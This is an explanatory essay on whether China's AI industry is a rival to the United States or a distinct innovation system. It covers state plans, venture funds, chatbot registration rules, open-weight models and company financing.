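# China's AI development: rival to the West or distinct innovation system?

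## The question and the main answers to it

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are in China and the United States. American officials commonly describe the Chinese effort as one side of a race that one country will win and the other lose (the rival reading). A number of analysts, many of them also American, reply that China has its own aims, way of funding research and measures of success, so "race" misdescribes what Chinese companies and officials are doing (the distinct-system reading).

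Two countries can organise research quite differently and still be rivals, though people often argue as if China had to be either a rival or a distinct innovation system. Countries are rivals when each wants something that the other's success would put out of reach. An innovation system is the way a country organises research, including who does it, who funds it, who makes the decisions and how results spread. The fact that Chinese companies give away models that American companies would sell is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about whether the two countries are competing. Similarly, a senator's speech about winning is weak evidence about how a laboratory in Hangzhou works.

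### Terms and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, writes in the commentary *China is running multiple AI races* that American firms have gathered hundreds of thousands of these chips into single clusters.

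An open-weight model lets anyone download and run its trained parameters, the numbers set during training. One example is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which the American firm Airbnb relies on for customer service. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to being given the recipe. He added that not every model advertised as open comes with full information about its training data.

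Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman gives the example of pilot projects in Wuhan that link traffic cameras and other sensors with autonomous vehicles. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Chan defines it as systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines it more strictly, as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains. Froman's definition also requires the AI to improve itself. A company could therefore meet Chan's definition and still fall well short of Froman's, and Edelman thinks one can argue that some form of AGI already exists.

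The table lists the companies that matter most to the comparison. The details about the Chinese laboratories come mainly from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American multinationals.

| Company | Country | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT models, mostly closed, with smaller open-weight versions |
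| Google | US | Gemini models, closed; smaller open-weight Gemma models; cloud computing |
| Anthropic | US | Claude models, closed |
| Meta | US | Llama, once the standard family of open-weight models |
| Nvidia | US | Chips, including those that most Chinese models run on |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen models, released openly to win cloud customers |
| DeepSeek | China | Open-weight models, released to attract researchers |
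| ByteDance | China | Doubao, a closed chatbot with over 100 million daily users |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi models for chatbots and for agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Models installed on business customers' own machines, over 60% of its revenue |
| MiniMax | China | Paid access for foreign developers, about 70% of its revenue |
| Huawei | China | AI chips, cloud services, phones |

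### What an innovation system is

The economist Christopher Freeman defined a national innovation system in 1987 as the network of public and private institutions whose activities and interactions "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies". Bengt-Åke Lundvall's wider definition of 1992 covers all the elements and relationships that interact, within a nation's borders, in the production, diffusion and use of new and economically useful knowledge. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) lists both definitions with three others and acknowledges that no single one has won acceptance. All of them emphasize links between institutions. A country may have excellent universities and factories and still innovate badly if little knowledge passes between them.

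Freeman's own example was Japan. He attributed its rise in electronics to an active state, its labour market and schools, and the *keiretsu*, groups of firms tied together by common ownership and informal relations. Japanese firms learned from abroad through trade and by taking foreign products apart, while the country limited foreign investment. Lundvall and Rikap (2022), in *China’s catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, place this study within Freeman's decades of work on why technological leadership passes from one country to another, as it passed from Britain to Germany and the United States when electricity and chemistry displaced steam and textiles.

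Freeman used the concept of a national innovation system to explain how a latecomer with different institutions could become a challenger, so the concept involved rivalry from the start. Lundvall and Rikap apply it to Chinese AI. The heading "Competing National Innovation Systems" in their book *The Digital Innovation Race* combines the two readings of China, as a rival and as a distinct system.

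The word "distinct" also needs some care. Fu and Qiao (2026), in *Innovation systems and evolutionary economics*, argue that modern innovation systems share a core in which firms do most of the innovating, the public pays for education and basic research, and governments stay involved throughout. In their view, national systems are variants of one design, shaped by their surroundings. Their cases from China show that the state's role also varies by sector. Large state-owned firms dominate high-speed rail, and the state directs the technology closely. The AI sector is made up of private companies, and the state works mostly through standards, support and creating a favourable environment.

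They also cite figures showing that the government's share of research and development spending in 2016 was 20% in China and 25.1% in the United States. These figures are a decade old, cover the whole economy, not just AI, and count China's state-owned enterprises as businesses, so they cannot show that the Chinese state is weak. They do show that "state-led versus private" is too crude a description of how the two systems differ.

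### The rival reading

Members of the Trump administration state the rival view most plainly. In recordings that open the Brookings podcast of June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls China second and "trailing substantially" and wants the United States to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum declares that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have voiced concern that China is eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). In November 2026, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi Jinping that America led the world in "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human abilities, and would oppose any global rules that might slow it (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In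 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*).

The main argument for treating AI as a race, which Graylin sets out fairly but rejects, is that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it lasts and may be permanent. On this view, the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the chips it needs. American export controls are meant to deny China those chips by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A more modest version of the argument does not depend on AGI. It holds that AI already matters for armies and for breaking into computer networks, so even a short lead is worth having. Chan, who dislikes the race metaphor, accepts this point. He thinks it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as good at finding security holes as Anthropic's Mythos and could try it on American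 defences.

Critics question the idea that the AI race has a finish line. Froman asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps six months to put itself in a categorically different position. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had estimated that China was three to six months behind. Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and he expects rivals to copy software faster.

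These are good questions, but they do not refute the argument. If AGI improves itself, as it does by Froman's definition, a six-month lead could grow while the other side tries to catch up. If progress after AGI remains gradual, a six-month lead gives little more than a head start in sales. Most of the disagreement about whether a race for AGI makes sense is about which of these would happen. That is uncertain, and knowing more about China would not resolve it.

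Edelman objects that officials in Washington largely use "race" to justify policies they already favour. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies have had their own reasons to promote the idea. But Edelman says the political and economic imperative in China does revolve around a race, more so than in the United States.

### The distinct-system reading

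Chan argues instead that Chinese companies are running several races at once, for efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Only a few of their leaders, such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, say much about AGI. In the podcast, Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it everywhere but don't see reaching one future threshold as the goal.

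Chinese laboratories use efficient methods to get more out of scarce compute. These include mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on any given piece of text, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. According to Chan, quantization can halve the memory a Qwen model needs without hurting its performance. He credits such methods for DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matching GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, may also explain some of V3.2's closeness to GPT-5. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan considers distillation a partial explanation at most, because the laboratories publish technical reports whose innovations American AI leaders recognise.

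In the race for adoption, companies give models away to attract users and developers, and earn money from cloud services and support. Physical integration means building AI into products such as phones whose assistant orders food by operating the apps itself, driverless taxis, and humanoid robots, which several Chinese firms hope to produce by the thousand. Froman makes a similar argument about manufacturing. He finds that China uses small AI applications as an input to production while American firms sell AI as a product, and he asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line".

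Froman says that China took this course "by choice or by necessity", but which of the two it was matters more than he suggests. If Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency mainly because they cannot buy enough Nvidia chips, they are trying to do what American laboratories do with fewer chips, and a large delivery of chips would make them behave more like OpenAI. If they pursue it because Beijing wants to upgrade the country's industry, they would remain different after the shortage ended. Chan thinks both are causes. He points out that after Washington relaxed its controls on one Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. That looks like a choice, though one made to gain independence from a rival.

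Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, partly holds both views. In an August 2025 essay quoted in New Savanna (2025), he and Selina Xu complained that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was making it neglect uses of existing technology. R&D World reports him saying that he once thought the United States and China were competing as peers and now finds the Chinese doing something "more different than I thought". Yet in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, Schmidt (2025) lists the contest between the two countries first among several overlapping ones and writes that AGI could shift the global balance of power.

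He is less inconsistent than he sounds. He and Xu warned that America "risks falling behind China", and Chan and Froman also address American readers who might be neglecting the contest that counts. All four describe China's system as distinct but still see a rivalry, only with a different goal. CSET disputes that the goal is different. Its analysts agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but they find that the state also backs the search for AGI, and by more routes than American companies try.

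### Four kinds of competition

Much of this dispute is about what kind of contest is under way, and Graylin offers a useful classification. A simple race has a clear finish line and one winner, for instance the first model to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. In an arms race, the parties rely on secrecy and on denying each other the means to compete. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners; Graylin's examples are robotics, AI agents and clean energy. A platform race never ends, and success means other people build on your technology, as they do with open models and cloud services.

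How much a lead matters depends on the kind of race. Being three months ahead decides a simple race. It may matter a good deal in an arms race, if the leader can use the weapon before the other side can counter it. In a platform race it can hardly matter, because developers often prefer the cheaper model they can adapt.

Graylin believes that the United States has invested in the first two kinds and China increasingly in the other two. This is plausible as a description of government policy, but it oversimplifies the two industries. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which puts them in a leading position in a platform race. Beijing has also responded to American chip controls with its own controls, as states do in an arms race.

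### Interdependence

*Hedged Bets*, by Richard Gray and Michael Gary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepts the distinct-system reading that America is betting on the frontier and China on application. But it argues that each strategy lacks something the other country has. The United States has deep capital markets and cloud infrastructure, while China has cheap, adaptable models and industrial capacity. The paper therefore asks "whether either can finish without the other's capabilities". It also doubts that China really leads in diffusion, since the surveys contradict one another.

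Part of their evidence is financial. The U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress, counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu, and 48 new listings since January 2024. The rest concerns the technology itself, and other writers add examples. Chan reports that many Chinese developers love using Claude while many American ones build on Chinese open models. Graylin mentions that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, presented as its own a model that turned out to be a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On the Chinese side, Caixin's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) describes a race between two systems whose separate strengths create "mutual dependency and constraint".

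Mutual dependence constrains countries by giving each leverage over the other, but it does not make them friendly. Froman describes this leverage as it stood in October 2025, when Washington was restricting the most advanced chips and Beijing was tightening its grip on the rare earths and other minerals that chipmaking requires. The dependencies are not equally deep. A company that uses Qwen because it is cheap could switch to an American model and pay more, whereas a Chinese laboratory cut off from foreign chips would have only weaker domestic ones. Beijing is also working to end its dependence. Chan says that China is trying to reproduce almost the whole global semiconductor industry within its own borders, which he believes no country has ever done. Gray and Gary describe the present well, but it is much less certain that their description will hold in ten years.

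### Four tests

These positions are hard to judge partly because people use evidence about one issue to settle another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that Americans combine talent, electricity, data and the use of open models into a single "AI race", although much of this has little effect on who builds the best models. Four questions keep the issues separate.

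1. Do the two countries want the same thing? The rival reading needs a shared prize, whether AGI, military advantage or world markets. Speeches are poor evidence here, because leaders have reasons to exaggerate both ambition and modesty; budgets and the work that laboratories actually do are better.
2. Do they organise the work differently? The distinct-system reading needs differences that go beyond a shortage of chips or money and would survive its end. Even large differences would not refute the rival reading, as Japan shows.
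3. Do they perform at the same level? A race for the frontier is close only if the lag, the number of months between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model matching it, is short or shrinking. The answer may differ between models, factory robots and everyday use, and a lead in one is no proof of a lead in another.
4. Do they depend on each other? The volume of trade and the number of shared users matter less here than what each side would lose if the other withdrew, and how long it would need to find a replacement.

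## How the Chinese state steers AI

Whether China organises AI work differently from the United States depends largely on what its government does and how much that affects companies. The best-known policy is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It expected the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan in 2030.

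China's 2017 AI plan combines state direction with company initiative, although American observers have often taken it as evidence that Beijing runs AI from the top. One of its four principles, "Market-Dominant", leaves companies to choose their technical approach and take the lead on product standards, while another invokes the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on large undertakings (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested a great deal of money and time in AI well before the government set any official targets.

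### From Beijing to the provinces

In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The leadership decides the fundamental problem of the period, which fills the top glass and spills over into more specific goals below. For AI, the industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with a three-year action plan that contained some concrete measures of progress (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). Provinces then set their own priorities. According to Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026), Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui have mostly tried to become leaders in innovation, while provinces with weaker AI industries, such as Yunnan, have used AI to build ties abroad.

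Local officials have had a personal reason to take part. The management professor Zhou Li'an is known for describing a "promotion tournament", in which lower and middle-ranking officials competed for promotion by producing economic growth. Sinification's *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026) reports that Zhou now sees problems with this system, partly because it encouraged officials to support local champions.

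Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used millions of government documents from 2004 to 2020 to trace how policies spread through this system. They found that individual officials drove much of the experimentation, and that localities adapted policies less after 2013, when the centre tightened its control. In the full working paper, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) estimate that the economic costs of centralising clearly exceeded the benefits, although competition among officials also distorted which policies spread. The documents cover all kinds of policy and end before the current AI boom, so they are evidence about how the government works in general, not about AI.

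The current central document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo said in the same forum that five-year plans have long been high-level guidance that leaves open how officials reach the goals. Much of the AI chapter concerns AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, and the plan includes a phrase about exploring paths to general AI. It would also give leading companies more say over technical routes, partners and spending in state research projects.

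Chorzempa finds it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. The largest difference he sees is that Washington mostly wants to remove obstacles, whereas Beijing also wants to organise the supply of chips, computing power and data.

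### State money

In December 2025 the central government opened a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. It put in 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) and hopes to bring the total to 1 trillion yuan with money from other sources, according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. The money passes through three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Each is worth over 50 billion yuan and feeds smaller funds, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). The State Council gives the fund a 20-year life and reserves at least 70% of its capital for early-stage companies. The fund can support other technologies as well as AI.

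Cities and districts have their own funds. In Pudong, a district of Shanghai, 540 fund managers had registered by the end of 2025, 70 of them backed by state capital (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong registered funds exceed 2 trillion yuan* (2026)).

State money can reach a leading AI company as a small share of a funding round, as it did at DeepSeek in Hangzhou. A hedge fund owns DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside investment for years. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the company's first outside round. Liang himself ultimately put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, while the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion, or about 2% (TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding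 Round* (2026)).

The state fund, however, got better terms than anyone else. Capacity, citing The Information, reports that other investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang and could not sell for five years, while the state fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and may sell at any time. A 2% investor cannot outvote the founder, but it can see more of the company than an outsider can. The government had not financed DeepSeek's rise and invested only after the company was famous.

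The American government has also become a shareholder, in the chipmaker Intel. According to CSIS, Chinese industrial policy often supports a whole sector and lets its firms compete, while the Intel stake suggests that Washington likes to pick a winning firm. This reverses the usual contrast between the two countries. One stake is weak evidence for a general claim about American policy, but it shows that a government can be "market-driven" in most of the economy and still choose a company to back.

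Companies' own spending is much larger than these public funds. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is more than nine times what the central government put into its 20-year venture fund. Bank loans might narrow the difference, though companies would have to repay them. Triolo notes that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

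### Purchasing and data centres

The Chinese government also steers AI as a customer. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Beijing promises to buy more domestically developed products, purchase computing services and encourage the leasing of computing power. It also wants to lower the cost of computing for small companies and open more government data to firms. Yang and Zhang, professors in London and Los Angeles, call the result a "state-orchestrated platform". They compare the state's role to that of Apple, which decides how its app store works but does not write most of the apps.

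The nearest American equivalent is the military budget. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts are small relative to the companies' revenues, but they make the federal government a direct customer of frontier AI developers that people usually cite as examples of private enterprise.

The two governments differ more over where data centres go. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes, in the DigiChina forum, how local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the capacity. Beijing is now taking back control of where they are built. It is building a national network that sends computing work to underused centres, and since 2022 a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute"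 has moved heavy computing to western provinces where energy is easier to get. The new energy plan also ties computing hubs to large renewable energy bases (MLex, *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers*, 2026).

In the United States, utilities, states and counties decide where private data centres are built, not the federal government, and voters can punish them. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates who campaigned on anger about data centres won races for the Senate or for governor in Texas, Ohio and other states. Of the tools in this section, siting is probably the one where "state-led" fits China best, though the central government took it up because local governments had used it badly.

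### Local competition and its costs

CSIS estimates that 80% of the contest for government support in China takes place at the local level. If dozens of cities each want a company in a favoured industry, many more companies enter than would survive without support. They cut prices to win customers, and profits fall. In electric vehicles, according to CSIS, total profits fell 33% between 2017 and 2024. Support is also unpredictable, because it lasts one year in 34% of industries and more than a decade in 24.5%. Investors who cannot tell how long it will last demand a higher return.

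The profit figure covers only electric vehicles, and the other three numbers describe Chinese industrial policy in general. All four may still be a fair guide to what happens in AI, but confirming that would take evidence specific to AI.

In June 2026 Chinese AI companies were offering discounts to win market share, which analysts described as a land grab (Jiang (2026), *AI for less*). Revenue from the AI laboratories of Rhodium's 13 companies covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The analysts Jiang quotes attribute the price war to shrinking differences between models and falling costs, either of which would push prices down without subsidies. The price war resembles the one in electric vehicles, but it is unclear how much local governments contribute to it.

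Beijing has campaigned for more than a year against price wars and other forms of "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition that benefits no one. The campaign "hasn't worked", according to Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit*, and regulators are now trying stricter accounting rules, faster payment of suppliers and smaller tax rebates. These measures target cars, solar panels and batteries, not AI.

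Yang and Zhang would say that low profits are partly the point. Many Chinese solar manufacturers are struggling, yet China controls over 80% of the supply chain for solar panels, and the country gains even when its companies don't. They think AI is taking the same path. One reason to doubt this is that a solar manufacturer with thin profits can keep making last year's panel, whereas an AI laboratory has to pay for a new and usually more expensive model every few months. The kind of price war that strengthened an export industry could leave a laboratory unable to train its next model.

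Local governments are also running short of money. Sinification describes a Chinese debate about this in October 2026, in which several economists doubted that the old model of debt and local champions could continue. The same month, the State Council told local governments to be careful about introducing AI in industries that employ many people.

The claim that government, companies and universities in Chinese AI work toward the same goals is sometimes based on *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña et al., posted in 2025). The paper uses expert interviews and the "Triple Helix", a model of innovation as the interplay of those three groups. It puts national and local government at the centre, but credits progress largely to a favourable setting, wide adoption and competition between regional clusters for talent and capital. It also reports gaps. The literature it discusses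 is mostly from before 2020, so it describes the industry as it was before chatbots.

Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, gives a reason to doubt that universities and companies are well aligned. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to use these breakthroughs. The 14th Five-Year Plan called once for strengthening companies' role in innovation, while the 15th has a whole chapter on it. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

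### Registration and content control

The Chinese government controls the release of AI services much more tightly than their development. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company may train a model without registering it, but before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, it generally has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values" and must not, for instance, encourage people to overthrow the state or damage national unity. The rules also forbid discrimination and the infringement of intellectual property.

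The first technical standard for the assessment, from 2024, made these requirements measurable. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers tested the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

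In the new Five-Year Plan, Beijing promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment. Regulators also act after AI products are released, through campaigns called "Qinglang" ("clean and bright"). These campaigns began in 2016 and target misinformation and other online content that regulators disapprove of. Mei Danowski, who studies Chinese cybersecurity, describes them in the DigiChina forum.

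Angela Huyue Zhang nonetheless considers China's approach to generative AI permissive. Regulators let companies go ahead and step in quickly when problems become visible, as they did with the internet industry. She admits that sudden interventions frighten investors. Her view is compatible with the strict release rules because they restrict what a chatbot may tell Chinese users but hardly affect which research a laboratory pursues.

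The United States has no such registration. Since July 2023, when seven companies promised the White House to test their models before release, federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. The constitutional protection of speech would also make a list of forbidden political answers very hard to defend in court. An executive order of July 2025 does try to influence content by telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but it applies to the models agencies buy, while the Chinese rules apply to models available to the general public.

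### Civilian AI and the military

In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for "military-civilian integration" in AI. It wanted research institutes, universities, companies and arms manufacturers to communicate regularly, and technology to move in both directions. Civilian researchers were to join defence projects, and the intended uses of AI included command and decision-making, war-gaming and equipment. The plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but it does not show that any particular company has given the army a model.

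Public evidence of actual military use is much scarcer, and one of the clearest cases involves an American model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for processing military intelligence. They didn't need Meta's help, since anyone can download Llama, and the army can use Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same way. Whether a company "shares" its open-weight models with the military therefore matters little. It would matter more if a company lent the army its engineers or gave it unreleased models, but outsiders can rarely see that.

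American companies also work for their military, under contracts that the government announces. The important difference may be whether a company can refuse. An American laboratory can turn down a contract and go to court if officials punish it. A Chinese laboratory that refused would be taking a larger risk, judging by what has happened to the country's technology entrepreneurs since 2020.

### Can officials choose the right projects?

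The economist Chenggang Xu gives a general reason to expect states to do badly at innovation. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) formalizes the argument. Nobody knows in advance which new ideas will work, so one way to sort them is to start many projects and stop those that disappoint. This works only if the funder actually stops paying, which economists call a hard budget constraint. Governments find this difficult because they tend to rescue projects they have started. Knowing this, they examine projects carefully beforehand, and their officials reject some promising ideas and delay others. The loss should be greatest in fields where people know least in advance about which ideas will work.

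Suppose that 5 of 100 ideas will succeed and no one can tell which. A committee that picks ten will find 0.5 successes on average. Investors who give all 100 a small sum and then drop the failures will find all five, but they will also pay for the 95 failures.

Xu's argument explains the unwanted data centres well, because officials committed money before anyone knew whether there was demand. It also fits what happened after a reform of China's budget law squeezed local finances and cities replaced subsidies with venture funds. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* reports that fewer firms entered, but those that did were better, and private investors put in more money. Tighter budgets seem to have improved the selection of firms, as Xu would predict, although the study covers venture funding in general, not AI specifically.

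Evidence from AI itself gives less support to the argument that officials choose firms badly. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, economists' summary of their research on VoxChina, compares the software output of Chinese AI firms that had government venture funding, private funding or none. The government funds chose firms that looked weaker at the start, yet those firms then grew faster than the ones with private backers. Some of that growth may be due to a low starting point or to government contracts that came with the money, but the result would still be surprising if officials were simply bad at choosing.

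The argument also depends on officials choosing which companies to back, which they mostly did not do for China's leading language models. Liang's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, and Alibaba paid for Qwen. Dozens of companies entered the market, and customers and private investors have been deciding which ones succeed. Xu's reasoning is more worrying for the next stage. If local governments keep weak companies alive, or if the new 20-year fund is slow to drop failing ones, China would lose the benefit of having started so many.

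### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who wrote *Breakneck*, calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". In an essay for The Freedom Frequency, he applies this contrast to AI. Engineers build, and since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. China also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. Lawyers protect what people create, so American entrepreneurs trust that they can keep their inventions and wealth, which helps explain why the United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars and China has none.

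Wang used to think that the engineering state would win in the long run if it solved its shortage of chips. He has become more doubtful over the past year because the American lead in computing power is still growing and the Chinese economy is weak. He also stresses the fear among people who run Chinese laboratories, who know that the government could crack down on them as it did on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020.

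The contrast with America's lawyerly society fits power plants and the siting of data centres well. It fits data centres overall less well, because America is building far more of them. Rhodium puts China's AI construction at only 15% to 20% of the American level. China can build quickly, but the gap exists partly because export controls restrict its access to chips and partly because American companies can raise money more easily.

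Like the United States, China uses law as a tool, and Zhang argues that it does so to help new technology along. Existing traffic law did not allow for cars without drivers, so regulators created zones where companies could test them and wrote rules on liability and insurance as they went. Baidu received the first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022, and such taxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities. When Zhang made the comparison in 2026, American companies had permission to run them commercially in six cities, though some of the companies had started years earlier.

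## How companies pay for research and why Chinese ones release their models

Chinese companies fund most of the work on the country's leading language models, and they have much less money for it than their American rivals. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which American companies rarely do, and any explanation of this has to take their smaller budgets into account.

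### Research networks around a single company

Freeman applied the idea of an innovation system to whole countries, and Lundvall and Rikap also apply it to single firms. They use the term "corporate innovation system" for a network of universities, institutes and smaller firms around one dominant company. That company sets the general direction and the results it wants, but leaves its partners some freedom in how to achieve them. The company and its partners are rarely equals. For example, Alibaba and Zhejiang University developed software together that makes product videos and agreed to set up joint institutes, but by May 2021 they had not applied for any joint patents.

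Lundvall and Rikap compared Alibaba and Tencent with Google, Amazon and Microsoft by looking at the topics and co-authors of the companies' scientific papers. Machine learning was the dominant topic at all five, and each company worked most often with universities in its home country.

| Papers up to 2019 | Alibaba | Tencent | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 685 | 643 | 6,447 | 824 | 17,405 |
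| Published in 2019 | 272 | 228 | 683 | 179 | 902 |
| Share with a co-author in the other country (US or China) | 37.1% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 23.6% |
| Countries represented | 33 | 26 | 83 | 53 | 111 |

Alibaba and Tencent started late, but by 2019 each was publishing more than Amazon. They worked with fewer countries than the three American companies did, but relied more on American co-authors than any of the three relied on Chinese ones. Microsoft, which has a long history of research in China, relied on Chinese co-authors the most of the three. Papers are an imperfect guide because companies differ in how much they choose to publish, but the location of the Chinese companies' laboratories also suggests that they relied on research abroad. Only two of the seven centres of Alibaba's research academy were in China, while three were in the United States, one in Israel and one in Singapore.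 Tencent had a laboratory in Seattle. Lundvall and Rikap think the two companies used these sites to make up for what China lacked, especially experienced researchers.

Alibaba and Tencent drew their strength from the home market, where Beijing's internet controls, often called the Great Firewall, kept out foreign competitors. Together they handled 94% of China's mobile payments, which gave them records of what people bought and whether they paid their debts. No American technology giant had such records on the same scale.

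This protection made the companies powerful enough to worry the government. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and the central bank wanted Ant to hand its credit data to a state-controlled scoring company. Foreign ownership was also a concern, and Beijing was starting to review the offshore holding companies it had tacitly accepted since the early 2000s. Through these, in early 2021, the Japanese group SoftBank held about 25% of Alibaba and the South African group Naspers held 31% of Tencent. American technology giants also clashed with their government, and Congress investigated their market power, but Lundvall and Rikap judged that China had gone further.

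Lundvall and Rikap's data stop three years before ChatGPT, and the industry has changed a good deal since. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no shopping site or payment app to collect data from. DeepSeek hardly resembles a company at the centre of a network it controls, since it shares its results with outsiders. Chinese companies have also taken on research they used to leave to others. In the figures Lundvall and Rikap cite, the second-largest source of AI papers after universities was companies in the United States and government institutes in China. The best-known Chinese models now come from companies.

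Chinese companies still use their networks abroad to find researchers, but they now also use them to rent chips, as ByteDance does in Norway. Their relationship with the state has changed least. They still depend on a home market that the government protects, and are still exposed to sudden intervention.

### Where the money comes from

Large Chinese technology companies pay for AI research mainly out of their other businesses. Revenue from AI covers only a small part of what the 13 listed companies in Rhodium's estimate are spending on infrastructure in 2026. The rest has to come from shopping, games, advertising, cloud services or borrowing. Google and Meta finance AI from older businesses too, but the United States also has OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn large revenues from models alone.

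80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The estimate must count only AI revenue, because Alibaba alone takes in over $100 billion a year. The gap in users is smaller. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. If these two chatbots are typical, Chinese companies earn much less per user.

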